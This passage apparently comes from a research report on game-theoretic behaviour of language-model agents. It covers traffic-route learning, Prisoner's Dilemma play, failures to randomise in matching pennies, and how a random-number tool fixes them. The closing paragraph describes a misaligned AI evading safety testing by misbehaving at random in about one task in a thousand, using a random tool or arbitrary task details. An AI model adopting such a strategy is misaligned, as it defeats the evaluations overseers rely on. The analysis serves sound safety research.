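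Learning might also lead agents to equilibria that are easy to compute, but the evidence from traffic models is mixed. Their equilibria are easy to compute, yet when language models revised their own route choices each day, travel patterns stayed unstable and did not reliably approach equilibrium. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, asked the model only which routes had worked well. A fixed rule then made those routes more likely to be chosen, in steps that shrank over time, and travel patterns came close to equilibrium on three road networks. This result depended on the fixed rule, so learning by a language model alone may not be enough to reach even an equilibrium that is easy to compute.

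Agents may also follow norms instead of calculating. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change the equilibria, yet how often the models cooperated depended on the stakes. Their behaviour also differed between English and Vietnamese, sometimes as much as it differed between models. They tended to defect towards the end, whereas in equilibrium they would defect from the first round. AISI lists as an open question whether ideas from behavioural economics would give meaningfully different predictions for powerful AIs.

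### Language models and randomisation

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested models on a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. Some models worked out the equilibrium and then did something else, whereas the argument from hardness suggests that agents fail to play equilibria because they can't find them.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
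| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Column is indifferent only if Row plays Top half the time, whatever k is. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row is indifferent when kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q), which gives q = 1/k. Raising Row's prize, k, should therefore change how often Column plays Left but not how often Row plays Top.

The opposite happened to Row. When k was 8, all six models Foster tested played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies if they reasoned before answering. People in an earlier experiment played Top 96% of the time. In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always computed the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action, and in one reply the model wrote that it had to "pick one".

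Average frequencies can hide the effect of the order in which a prompt lists the actions. When k was 2, the models playing Row appeared to mix evenly, but Gemma 4 chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Its choices looked evenly mixed because half the prompts listed Top first.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned random numbers. The table shows how often they used it when k was 4 or 8, and how far their choice frequencies were from equilibrium, averaged over all values of k. Even exact equilibrium play would have shown an error of one to two percentage points by chance.

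| Model | Decisions in which it used the tool | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | Nearly all | 2.2 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 85% | 4.8 |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 94% | 5.4 |
| **Qwen3.8** | 62% | 8.5 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 38% (k = 8 only) | 12.0 |
| **Gemma 4** | 7% | 19.1 |

Against the last four models, an opponent that had studied half of the model's replies could earn about 4% to 14% more than its own equilibrium payoff. The gain was not statistically significant against Haiku and Luna. Since many users may deploy the same model, an opponent could learn patterns in the model's replies from one user's agent and exploit them against another's.

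In a second task, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. Without the tool, their choice frequencies differed from those probabilities by 15 to 19 percentage points on average when they reasoned, mostly because they almost always chose the likelier action. With the tool, the error fell to between 1 and 3 points. Showing a model its own earlier choices did not help much. When Gemma 4 was told to choose evenly, all 48 of its sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each action, compared with about 12 expected from independent coin tosses.

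Skill at familiar games also doesn't reliably predict skill at unfamiliar ones. According to *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a base model recalled the answers to named games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of computing them. After training on newly generated payoff tables, with a reward for low exploitability, the model could also handle tables of other sizes. A weakness in today's models may disappear once developers train models to correct it.

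Difficulty with randomising also affects the testing games, in which a misaligned AI that can't recognise tests does best by misbehaving at random in about one task in a thousand. The models Foster tested could not reliably follow such a rule unaided. An analyst should not rely on this limitation, because a random-number tool largely removed it, and an AI might get a similar effect by basing its choice on some arbitrary detail of each task.
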